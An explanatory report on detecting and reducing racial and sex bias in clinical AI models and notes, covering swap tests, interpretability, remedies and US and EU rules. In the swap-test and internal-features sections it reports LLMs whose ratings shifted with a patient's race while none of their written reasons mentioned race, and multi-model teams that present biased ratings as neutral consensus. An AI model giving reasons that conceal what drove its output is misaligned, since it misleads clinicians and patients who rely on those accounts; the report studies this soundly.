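Chance variation in training can also produce gaps between groups. In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) trained models on the same kinds of tasks and the same Boston data, using 1,000 pairs of random seeds. The seeds set a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Models whose overall AUCs were within 0.01 of each other had very different gaps. For most tasks, a model that looked fair on one set of patients was hardly more likely than others to look fair on another set.

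Small samples explain much of this variation. The test data for predicting death included only 49 Asian patients. If they died at the rate in *Hurtful Words*, about 13%, there would be six or seven deaths, and missing one more would lower recall by about 15 percentage points. When Amir and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, the results for white patients varied about as widely. A hospital that compares groups should therefore train its model several times and report how much the gaps vary.

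As with the cost algorithm, none of these comparisons can detect label bias. Zhang and colleagues took nearly all their outcomes from billing codes, so their recall figures leave out any cases that doctors failed to diagnose.

### Swap a detail

In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes only a stated attribute or a suspected proxy to see whether it affects the model's output.

In *Hurtful Words*, researchers gave SciBERT a sentence adapted from real notes about a patient who became violent and had the model fill in where the patient was sent. It filled in "hospital" when the patient was "white" or "caucasian" and "prison" when the patient was "black" or "african american". Changing the race changed the answer, but one sentence cannot show how common such associations are.

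A swap can reveal a difference that comparing accuracy misses. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested teams of LLMs that discuss a case before rating its urgency. They used 120 real emergency cases from the Boston hospital and made versions of each that differed only in the patient's stated race. Each team had five copies of the same model. Each copy rated the case alone, revised its rating over two rounds after receiving some of the others' ratings, and passed it on for a final decision. The researchers tried five models and four patterns of communication.

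In all 20 combinations, the teams rated the Black version of a case as more urgent on average than the white version. The gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 of a level on the five-level Emergency Severity Index. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving five in every hundred patients up one level.

Accuracy checks did not reveal the problem. The average distance between a team's rating and the level in the hospital's record differed between the two races by at most 0.044 of a level, but race changed so few ratings that it could not have moved this average much. Reading one patient's file would not have revealed the problem either, because each rating looked reasonable alone. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering" because a biased decision looks like a neutral consensus.

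A swap test on a single model would have revealed the racial gap. Before any discussion, the individual models rated the Black and white versions differently in 6% to 11% of cases. Of these 574 differences, 462 made the Black version more urgent and 112 made the white version more urgent, whereas chance would have split them about evenly. Discussion can cancel out errors that differ between models, but it mostly preserved this gap because all the models were biased in the same direction.

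The evidence that teamwork can create a new bias is much weaker. It comes from ten cases, with one model and one pattern of communication. Partway through the discussion, the teams became more likely to recommend scans for men, but neither their first answers nor their final decisions showed a gap between the sexes.

Swap tests mislead when the edit changes more than race or sex. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six LLMs 150 medical exam questions and put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before each. This changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers. But the program that added the phrases used the age of 45 whenever a question did not open with a patient's age, even if the question was about a newborn. It also added a phrase to a question about a study's statistics, which involved no patient. Some answers may have changed because the question had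 become confusing rather than because of race or sex.

Adding a detail can also have an effect regardless of what the detail is. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) had ten LLMs rate the urgency of children's emergency visits, then added one line about a detail such as race, insurance, the need for an interpreter or arrival by ambulance. The researchers instructed the models to ignore such details, but the added line still changed 16.0% of the ratings by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After they trained that model further on triage cases, the figure fell to 5.3%.

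These figures compare a case with the extra line to one without it, so they include any effect of adding a line, whatever it says. In the earlier test of ambulance arrival and other proxies, Zhang found that some details changed the ratings whether they were worded favorably or unfavorably. A fairer comparison would use two versions of equal length, such as "commercially insured" and "uninsured", and a third with an irrelevant line.

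The auditor also has to decide which changes count as bias. Aljohani and colleagues accept that some context can matter medically. For example, the ambulance crew in their test had also called ahead to the hospital, which crews often do when a patient is seriously ill.

Even a well-designed word swap does not reproduce the difference between real groups' notes. Changing "Black" to "white" in a note still leaves the word "Baptist", the emergency arrival, the missing description of the skin and the remark that the patient is a poor historian. The test measures the effect of changing one word, but the gap between two groups of patients comes from everything that differs between their notes.

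An attribute-blind model will pass a test that swaps the patient's race in the original note, because redaction deletes the word, so the model receives identical text and gives identical scores. But in the simulation by Adam and colleagues, a model of this kind still reproduced about a third of an old racial gap in treatment.

Swapping proxies as well makes the test more realistic, but the auditor can only swap those that somebody has thought of. Changing many details also makes it harder to keep the medical facts the same. If the auditor replaces "difficult stick" with a phrase more typical of white patients' notes, the edit removes the fact that the patient's veins are hard to access along with the clue to race.

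### Compare decisions with independent outcomes

To test whether equal scores mean equal need, an auditor needs an outcome that does not depend on how the hospital records each group. The auditor then checks whether Black and white patients with the same score are equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues came close to such an outcome with chronic conditions and blood tests, and Jarrett's team used later deterioration in emergency patients.

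Comparing a model's urgency ratings with staff's past ratings cannot show whether the model is fair, because the staff ratings may themselves be biased. Wang and colleagues judged accuracy by the urgency level in the hospital's record, but Aljohani and colleagues cite studies finding that the levels staff assign differ by sex, race, language and insurance. Suppose a model rated Black patients as more urgent than staff did. It might be correcting an error if staff had rated them as less urgent than equally ill white patients, but if staff had rated everyone correctly, it would be giving Black patients priority that others needed more. Only data on the patients' later health could distinguish the two cases.

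Treatment can make this test misleading. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients have the same score and the same 20% risk of dying if untreated. Treatment halves that risk, but the hospital treats everyone in group A and only half of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 1,000 | 500 |
| Deaths among treated patients | 100 | 50 |
| Deaths among untreated patients | 0 | 100 |
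| Death rate | 10% | 15% |

An auditor could conclude that the model underestimates risk in group B, even if the scores were right and the group had more deaths because it received worse care. Differences in care could also hide a real error. If group B were sicker than its scores implied but got better treatment, the death rates might be equal. The auditor therefore needs to know who received which treatment.

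Missing patients cause a similar problem. Suppose the hospital learns the outcome only for people who come back, and sicker patients are more likely to return in one group than in the other. Pfohl and colleagues show that when patients' presence in the data depends on both their outcome and their group, even the best model of those data may be wrong about the wider population. Correcting this with the same data requires an assumption about who is missing and why. The hospital could avoid some of the problem by following up a random sample of patients from each group, but this costs far more than analyzing existing records.

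### Inspect the model's internal features

A language model turns a note into long lists of numbers and uses them to compute its answer. Researchers can look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to race or sex, change those patterns, and see how the output changes. This tests how race or sex affects the model's internal computation, and it might reveal an association that nobody thought to test with a swap.

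Ahsan and Wallace studied two small Google models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into about 16,000 features, each tending to become active for a particular theme. They then searched for the features that best separated Black patients' discharge summaries from white patients'. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.72 in the larger model and 0.63 in the smaller one, although few of the summaries stated race.

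The feature became strongly active at the words "African American" and at mentions of some conditions more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also became active at mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds, jail and fights with the police.

To test whether the feature affects answers, the researchers gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening the corresponding feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

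The size of this effect should be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers chose how much to strengthen the feature partly by looking for settings that produced many "yes" answers without degrading the text. The result shows what can happen when the feature is strongly amplified, not how often a Black patient would be called belligerent in normal use. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and jail, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly rather than through race.

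The prompt told the models to state the patient's race first, and after the change they usually wrote that the patient was Black. But none of the reasons they then gave for their answers mentioned race. Wang and colleagues found something similar without altering a model's internal numbers. In a rerun with two of their models, the final ratings for the Black and white versions differed in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 written reasons for these ratings mentioned race. Some of those differences were probably due to chance, but a doctor could not have spotted the rest by reading the reasons.

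Ahsan and Wallace also tried switching the feature off. This worked fairly well on the simple task of inventing a patient with a given condition. When asked for a patient who abused cocaine, the smaller model described a Black patient 88% of the time. Switching off the feature lowered this to 46%, compared with 64% when they only told the model to avoid stereotypes.

Switching off features related to race was much less reliable on realistic tasks. The models judged from summaries of real hospital stays whether a patient was at risk of a condition, or decided whether a patient in a written case should get pain medication. Stating that the patient was Black instead of white shifted the models' answers in all five combinations of task and model. Switching off seven to nine race-related features left the gap unchanged in three combinations and reduced it only slightly in the other two. The researchers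 suggest that in complex cases, race is spread over many features and mixed with medical ideas, so nobody can remove it cleanly.

An auditor can also misread what a feature represents. An existing catalog, based on general text, labeled one feature as references to vehicle maintenance. In the discharge summaries, that feature was active on mentions of heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace had to write new descriptions from clinical text before they could interpret the features.

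*Tracing the Latent Threads* (January 2026), the study in which small LLMs guessed patients' race from their language or country, also examined the models' internal units. Hu and colleagues found that stated race and indirect clues involved partly different units. The units linked to stated race corresponded to words such as "Asian" and "African", and those linked to indirect clues to places such as Russia and Haiti. An auditor who searches only for units linked to stated race could therefore miss some of the proxies that remain after redaction.

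The researchers then altered units linked to the racial group that each model most often guessed wrongly. Altering the units tied to stated race removed that wrong answer, even though the notes gave only indirect clues. At the mildest setting, this corrected all of Qwen2.5's errors of this kind, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's. However, all those patients were white, and pushing a model away from "Asian" left only "white" and "Black" as answers, so it could improve without getting better at interpreting the clues. Altering the units tied to indirect clues worked less well.

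Strong activity is also an unreliable sign of a unit's influence. In Llama, the units tied to indirect clues for Asian patients were highly active whatever answer the model gave, but altering them had a relatively small effect. Hu and colleagues also did not test whether any of these units affect diagnoses or treatment. For now, inspecting units is more useful for suggesting what to test than for showing that a model is safe. It also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which hospitals do not get with most commercial LLMs.

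### Which test detects which failure

| Test | Failure it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the attribute | Redacted notes that still reveal race or sex | Whether the model uses the information; label bias |
| Compare errors and calibration | Predictions that fit the record less well for one group | Label bias |
| Swap a detail | A response to a stated attribute, a known proxy or a choice of words | Proxies that nobody swapped; label bias |
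| Compare with independent outcomes | Label bias; scores that understate one group's need | Whether the model or unequal treatment caused the gap |
| Inspect internal features | Associations between race and other ideas inside the model | Associations spread over many features; the effect on patients |

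## Remedies: removing the signal, correcting the record or using race openly

When an audit finds a problem, developers can try to remove the remaining signs of race or sex from the notes, correct the record, or give the model the attribute openly. The best choice depends largely on whether the recorded difference between the groups is real, which most of the tests can't determine.

Suppose a hospital records an outcome 10 percentage points more often in group A than in group B, and its notes contain nothing that predicts the outcome except clues to the group. By the formula given earlier, the gap between the groups' average model scores equals the recorded gap times R², the share of the variance in group membership that the model's inputs explain. If the model receives the group as an input, R² is 1 and the scores differ by the full 10 points. R² was about one third for the Boston nursing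 notes, which would give a gap of about 3 points. If developers could remove every clue, R² and the gap would both be 0.

| What the model receives | Gap in average scores | If the true gap is 10 points | If there is no true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and the patient's group | 10 points | Correct | 10 points too large |
| Redacted notes | About 3.3 points | 6.7 points too small | 3.3 points too large |
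| Notes with every clue removed | 0 points | 10 points too small | Correct |

In this example, ordinary redaction gives the wrong answer whether or not the recorded difference between the groups is real. Telling the model each patient's group gives the right answer if the difference is real, and removing every clue to the group gives the right answer if it is not. Correcting the record brings the recorded difference closer to the true one, so that a model given the group would be right in both cases, but it usually takes the most time and money.

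### Deleting the telling words

Adam and colleagues could still predict race after deleting the 25 words most predictive of each group. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues tried a similar method for sex and also measured how much medical information it removed.

In one study, researchers tested whether deleting 20 hand-picked words, including common pronouns, from about 1,300 public clinical documents would stop a model from identifying a patient's sex. They scored the model on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BERT, a general language model, scored 0.94 on the original text. With the words deleted, it did no better than guessing after one training pass through the documents, but it scored 0.88 after ten passes. A developer who stopped after one pass would have wrongly concluded that deleting the 20 words was enough.

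The researchers next ranked every word in the Boston notes in MIMIC-III by how much its use differed between notes on women and notes on men, and deleted words from the top of the list. Deleting the first 268 words, which accounted for 10% of the total difference, lowered the score from above 0.9 to about 0.2, though longer training might have recovered some of the lost signal too. Further deletions had little effect until the researchers had removed nearly 80% of the difference, when the score fell to about zero.

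To measure how much medical information the trimming removed, Minot and colleagues trained models to identify the ten most common diagnoses from the trimmed notes. Even after heavy trimming, most of these models lost only 5% to 40% of their score, but the one for urinary tract infection lost all its predictive power. That model was weak to begin with (its score was about 0.2), but there is also a plausible medical reason. These infections are more common in women and present differently in the two sexes, so the words that reveal a patient's sex also help with the diagnosis. "Hysterectomy", "scrotal" and "parathyroid" were also high on their list, and a doctor would not want a model to lose any of these.

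The same conflict arises with race, since deleting "sickle" would also hide sickle cell disease. Patients whose illness is most closely tied to their group lose the most. Cleaning the text would also leave in place the clues to race that Velichkovska and colleagues found in vital signs.

### Training a model to hide the attribute

Developers can leave the notes unchanged and change what the model retains from them. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains the model to prevent a second network from predicting the patient's race or sex. A new classifier could still recover the attribute from their model.

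The method reduced accuracy very little. Across the clinical tasks, the performance of the original and adjusted models had a correlation of 0.996. But the method only slightly reduced the number of tasks with a significant gap in recall between men and women, and did not seem to reduce the gaps in specificity. Results for ethnicity, language and insurance were similar. The researchers applied the method while the model was learning the general language of the notes, before they trained it to predict diagnoses. This may be why it did little to even out errors in diagnosis.

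Adversarial training has worked better on other kinds of data. *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (2023) applied it to rapid diagnosis of COVID-19 in emergency admissions at four UK hospital trusts. In *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* (2023), it made error rates more equal across ethnic groups, and a method that rewards a model for fair decisions did even better. Giving more weight to patients from smaller groups did not help. In a second task, predicting discharge, AUCs ranged from 0.818 to 0.875, and the highest came from an XGBoost model that used neither adversarial training nor the reward method.

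These models did not use clinical notes. Equal error rates are also a less demanding goal than making race impossible to recover. A model with similar error rates in two groups can still predict more disease in the group that has more of it. If a model's internal numbers carry no trace of the group, both groups must get the same average score. When a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another of equal size, the most accurate shared average is 15%, which underestimates risk in the first group.

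*Debias-CLR* (2024) used a related method on the records of patients with heart failure and reported that the fairer model predicted length of stay as accurately as before. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the predictions were right for every group, since hospitals may keep equally ill patients for different lengths of time. Editing a finished model has been less successful. When Ahsan and Wallace switched off race-related features, most of the racial gaps on realistic tasks remained.

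### Rewriting the note in neutral language

An LLM could rewrite "claims to be in pain" as "is in pain" before the prediction model receives the note. Such rewriting was of limited help in *Artificial Intolerance*, even though the prompt defined each type of stigmatizing language. The researchers suggest that LLMs are poor at recognizing the wording that influences them.

Rewriting can also change the medical facts. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite 63 notes from a German psychiatric clinic in empathetic language that patients could understand. They told it to include only information stated explicitly in the note. Three psychiatrists then compared the versions.

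One original note read "No suicidality." The rewritten version read that the patient did not express suicidal thoughts, which is weaker because the psychiatrist's phrase also covers intentions and behavior. In another note, a patient felt she was sleeping but did not check the clock. In the rewritten version, she slept but felt as if she did not, which suggests a sleep disorder. Other errors included attributing one person's actions to another and expanding abbreviations incorrectly.

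The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Their goal was also broader than removing stigma, and the rewritten notes were 39% longer on average. But the suicidality example shows a risk that remains with better models. A more considerate sentence can lose the precise meaning of a short clinical phrase, and a model that predicts self-harm would need that meaning. Rewriting also cannot restore anything the clinician left out, such as a patient's pain.

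### Choosing or collecting a better label

Changing what a model predicts can help more than changing its inputs, as the corrected cost algorithm showed. That correction was possible because the insurance records already contained diagnoses.

When the record misses cases, the hospital has to collect new data. In the invented hospital used earlier to explain disparate censorship, 20 of 800 untested patients in group A had the disease, compared with 50 of 875 in group B. If the hospital tested 200 randomly chosen untested patients from each group, it would expect to find about five cases in group A and 11 in group B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would therefore need a larger sample to estimate how many cases the record misses in each group, and about 96% of the people it tested would not have the disease.

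That may be acceptable for a cheap blood test. It is much harder to justify for a test that is painful or uses radiation, and patients would have to agree to it. A hospital could at least start with the diagnoses where missed cases do the most harm.

### Changing how clinicians write

Better writing would help patients even if no model used the notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large survey in which 10% of patients who had read their notes felt judged or offended. It cites an experiment in which clinicians who read "substance abuser" were more likely to blame the patient than those who read "person with substance use disorder".

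Software that drafts notes may be the easiest place to intervene, because a hospital can change the software's instructions once for every clinician. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, cite a test of 14 LLMs on 60 clinical questions. Adding guidelines to the prompt on how to write about addiction reduced stigmatizing language by almost 30%. Clinicians may still add stigmatizing language to a neutral draft, since Zhou and colleagues found that they added listed terms more often than they removed them.

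Software could also warn clinicians as they write. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* (2025) describes a plan for such a system, called ENGAGE, which would find stigmatizing language in home care notes and suggest replacements. The researchers plan to interview nurses and patients about which terms to avoid and to study the records of about half a million patients, but the paper reports no results yet.

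A change in writing affects only new notes, so models trained on past records would still learn from the old wording for years. It could also hide unequal treatment. A doctor who still distrusts a patient might stop writing "claims" but prescribe no more pain relief than before. The model would then learn from a neutral note and an unequal treatment decision.

### How accurate are the detectors?

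In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, published in April 2026, Xavier, Carrington and Lambert tested two versions of Llama. The larger version, which has 8 billion parameters and is small by current standards, caught 94% of stigmatizing text but recognized only 47% of neutral text. George Mason University publicized the study that July in *Can AI help make medical records less biased?*

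The study used 3,643 notes on patients with hospital-acquired complications such as falls and infections. Human annotators had labeled 1,783 of the notes as stigmatizing. Some prompts included three examples each of stigmatizing and neutral language, while others contained only the instruction. The table shows the results at the lowest randomness setting.

| Model | Examples in the prompt? | Stigmatizing notes caught | Neutral notes recognized |
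|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 94.1% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 15.2% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 28.9% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 2.0% | 99.7% |

The main figures therefore depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included examples, the larger model flagged far more notes as stigmatizing, which increased both correct flags and false alarms. It often made mistakes on long notes about complex illnesses, where the models sometimes flagged ordinary medical phrases such as "controlled diabetes".

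False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where nearly half of the notes were stigmatizing. Himmelstein and colleagues found stigmatizing language in only 25 of every 1,000 admission notes. At that rate, the larger model would catch about 24 of the 25 but would also flag 513 neutral notes. Fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct, and clinicians would soon ignore the warnings.

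Detectors do much better after training on labeled examples, at least on text similar to those examples. Sethi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to find stigmatizing language about addiction in the Boston notes. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases it catches, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The trained model's F1 scores for stigmatizing and neutral notes averaged 0.97, compared with 0.68 for a search for listed words.

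They then tested the detector on 288,130 notes from Wisconsin, only 0.72% of which were labeled stigmatizing. Its average score across neutral and stigmatizing notes fell to 0.76. With so many neutral notes, the score for that group must have been close to 1, so the score for stigmatizing notes was only a little above 0.5. On a balanced sample from the same hospital system, the detector caught at least 95% of the stigmatizing notes. Together, these figures imply that little more than a third of its flags in the full set were correct.

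Some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes. An addiction specialist reviewed 93 of the model's false alarms on the Boston notes and judged that ten of the notes were stigmatizing after all. But one of the most common terms counted as stigmatizing was "alcoholic cirrhosis", a widely used name for a disease.

A detector of biased language can also fail on a different kind of note from those it was trained on. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues trained a model on notes about births in New York. It had an F1 score of 0.96 on similar notes but below 0.70 on discharge summaries from several specialties in Boston. A hospital would probably need its own labeled examples for each specialty.

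Training a detector on more examples can raise its overall score but make its accuracy less even across patient groups. In a test on 5,043 sentences from Boston, Chen and colleagues got an F1 score of 0.90 from an LLM given 32 labeled sentences, and 0.93 from a model trained on 3,543. But the trained models' accuracy varied more by sex, age and race than that of LLMs given up to 16 examples of each kind. If a detector missed a larger share of the stigmatizing sentences about one group, a larger share would remain in that group's notes.

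These results are good enough to flag notes for human review, but not to delete text automatically. Hospitals should also be careful about scoring clinicians on how many flags they get. A doctor could avoid a flag by not mentioning a missed dose, when a note explaining why the patient missed it would be more useful.

### Giving the model race openly

When the same recorded fact means different things in different groups, a model may need the patient's group as an input to use that fact correctly. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied this problem with family histories of colorectal cancer. They did not use clinical notes, but the same problem can arise in notes because clinicians commonly record family history there after asking the patient.

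Their data covered 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know (7.2% compared with 4.4%). Yet they were slightly more likely to develop the cancer within ten years. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no measurable difference among Black participants.

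The researchers built one model without race and one with it. The model without race had to use the same weight for family history for everyone, which raised the predicted odds by 26%. In the model with race, family history raised the predicted odds by 80% for white participants and 2% for Black participants. That model also gave Black participants with no reported family history 38% higher odds than similar white participants.

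The race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants, and adding race improved calibration for both. With race added, Black participants made up 74.4% of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%, which could lead to more screening. Ranking barely improved, with the AUC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

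Zink and colleagues attribute much of the result to less reliable family histories, but missing histories alone would have only a small effect. Suppose 10% of people in both groups have a family history that doubles their risk, and the record includes 90% of these histories for white people and 50% for Black people. A recorded history would still multiply the risk by 1.98 for white people and 1.90 for Black people, because the recorded histories are still true. For a recorded history to stop predicting higher risk among Black participants, some of their reports would have to be wrong, or something else would have to hide the effect.

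Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history, so the new weight on family history also cannot be the main reason they make up a larger share of the high-risk half. Most of the increase in their share must come from the general rise in their predicted risk, which the researchers say probably reflects several causes, including differences in screening and access to care. The study is therefore good evidence that race improved calibration, but weaker evidence that it did so by correcting for poor family history data.

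A second cancer study shows that adding race to a model can help some groups and harm others. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) used records of 4,230 patients in Southern California who had undergone surgery for colorectal cancer. Its models flagged anyone whose predicted risk of recurrence within three years was at least 5%.

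| Group | Recurrences missed without race | Recurrences missed with race | False alarms without race | False alarms with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Without race, the model missed a much larger share of recurrences in every minority group than among white patients. Adding race reduced misses in the minority groups but increased them among white patients, so the overall share missed barely changed (7.2% without race and 7.3% with it). It also widened the gap in false alarms. Calibration improved for Black patients, but the model without race did slightly better for both Black and white patients on a measure that weighs the benefit of catching a recurrence against the harm of false alarms.

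Some of these differences depend on very few patients. Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients had only about 60 recurrences, so the fall from 10.0% to 1.6% means a drop from about six missed recurrences to one.

### Where supporters and opponents disagree

The argument for a race-aware model has four premises:

1. Groups differ in risk, or in what their records mean, in ways that the other inputs do not capture.
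2. A model without race therefore makes larger errors for some groups.
3. Adding race reduces those errors.
4. More accurate predictions lead to better care.

The two cancer studies support the claim that groups differ in ways the other inputs miss. Many opponents reply that race is a social category, not a biological one. In the American Medical Association article *Why eGFR-reporting change helps tackle kidney disease inequities*, a kidney specialist objects that two people with identical laboratory results got different estimates of kidney function because of their skin color. This is a good argument against using race as a stand-in for muscle mass, but it does not show that race has no predictive value.

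A better reply is that developers should directly measure the living conditions and medical care that make race predictive. Zink and colleagues tried this with education, income and insurance, but family history was still more predictive for white participants. Other causes may be easier to measure, and a model that includes them would rely less on race.

A race-blind model also makes smaller errors when it uses notes. The cancer models had few inputs, whereas notes contain many clues to race, so a note-based model already captures part of any real difference between groups. Adding race explicitly therefore helps less, although without it the model still underestimates the difference.

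Whether adding race reduces errors depends mainly on the label. If doctors miss more cases in one group, a model with race learns the full false difference, as the first table in this section shows. Zink and colleagues themselves warn about this. Small groups create another problem. Khor and colleagues tried two models that let every input have a different weight in each group, and both ranked patients less accurately overall than the model without race.

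Whether accurate predictions improve care depends on what a high score leads to. Adding race to the model by Zink and colleagues would move more Black people toward screening, whereas its use in the old kidney formula moved them away from transplants. Even where adjusting for race helps, patients could reasonably object to doctors judging them by the average for their race. Predictions from a blind model also rely on averages, taken over patients with similar notes, but the history of race in medicine makes using race harder to accept. Doctors might also take the adjustment as evidence of a biological difference between races.

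Developers can also use race in training but not when they score patients. In the earlier invented example of a treatment gap, one irrelevant word was a proxy for the group, and it lost all its weight once the model received the group. The developers could then replace each patient's group with the average of the two groups, and every patient would score 0.65, whether or not their notes contained the word. This removes the proxy effect without deleting any text. It is harder with a language model, which has no separate weight for each word, and it would be the wrong choice if the difference between the groups were real.

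### What happened after formulas dropped race

The kidney formula is the best test so far of removing race. Oza (2026) reports in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* that the national transplant network also required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed.

A March 2026 study led by Khazanchi evaluated that correction. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, more than 21,000 candidates gained waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* calls the policy a reparative strategy.

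Supporters of race-free medicine can fairly count this as a success, but the study does not measure the effect of deleting race alone. Hospitals removed race from the formula, but they also used it openly to repair the damage. The correction applied only to Black patients, so hospitals had to know which patients were Black.

A new formula also changes little if doctors do not act on it. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024) describes the first study of how the race-free formula affected clinical decisions. The study used data on more than half a million patients, and its paper is titled *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, according to Stanford FSI. Khor and colleagues cite research finding that formulas that leave out race underestimate kidney function to different degrees in Black and white people. An estimate that is too low can lead a doctor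 to reduce the dose of a drug the patient needs.

The change is still incomplete. In October 2026, McGovern reported in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems had adopted the new kidney formula unevenly. Durham (2025) counted 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity in March 2025, along with 15 medications, five medical devices, five laboratory results and one therapy recommendation. The kidney evidence does not settle whether to remove race from each of these, because using it may correct a real error in some and create one in others.

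### Who has to look for proxies

The main US rule is section 92.210 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act. It applies to "patient care decision support tools", which include both simple formulas and AI. As issued, the rule bars hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding from using these tools to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. Those two duties took effect in May 2025.

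The duty to identify tools is poorly suited to proxies. A redacted, attribute-blind model has no input that openly measures race, so a hospital could argue that it does not have to examine the model. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but it does not explicitly require the hospital to look for words such as "Baptist" or "husband".

The federal government is also narrowing its requirements, according to an article by Runquist published on November 26, 2026, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on the 2024 version. Runquist recommends that health systems set their own standards and offers a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it, sample contract clauses, and criteria for deciding when a model should keep race or ancestry as an input.

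The European Union puts more of the responsibility on developers. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, explain that under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, medical AI can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as certain medical devices, or has one of the uses the Act lists. The developers of high-risk systems, and in some cases the organizations that use them, must identify, document and reduce risks to health and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use. The Act also sets requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

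Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not the model receives race as an input. Most tests for proxies need data on racial or ethnic origin, and the article lets developers process that data under strict conditions to detect and correct such bias. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, so the dates that apply may have changed.
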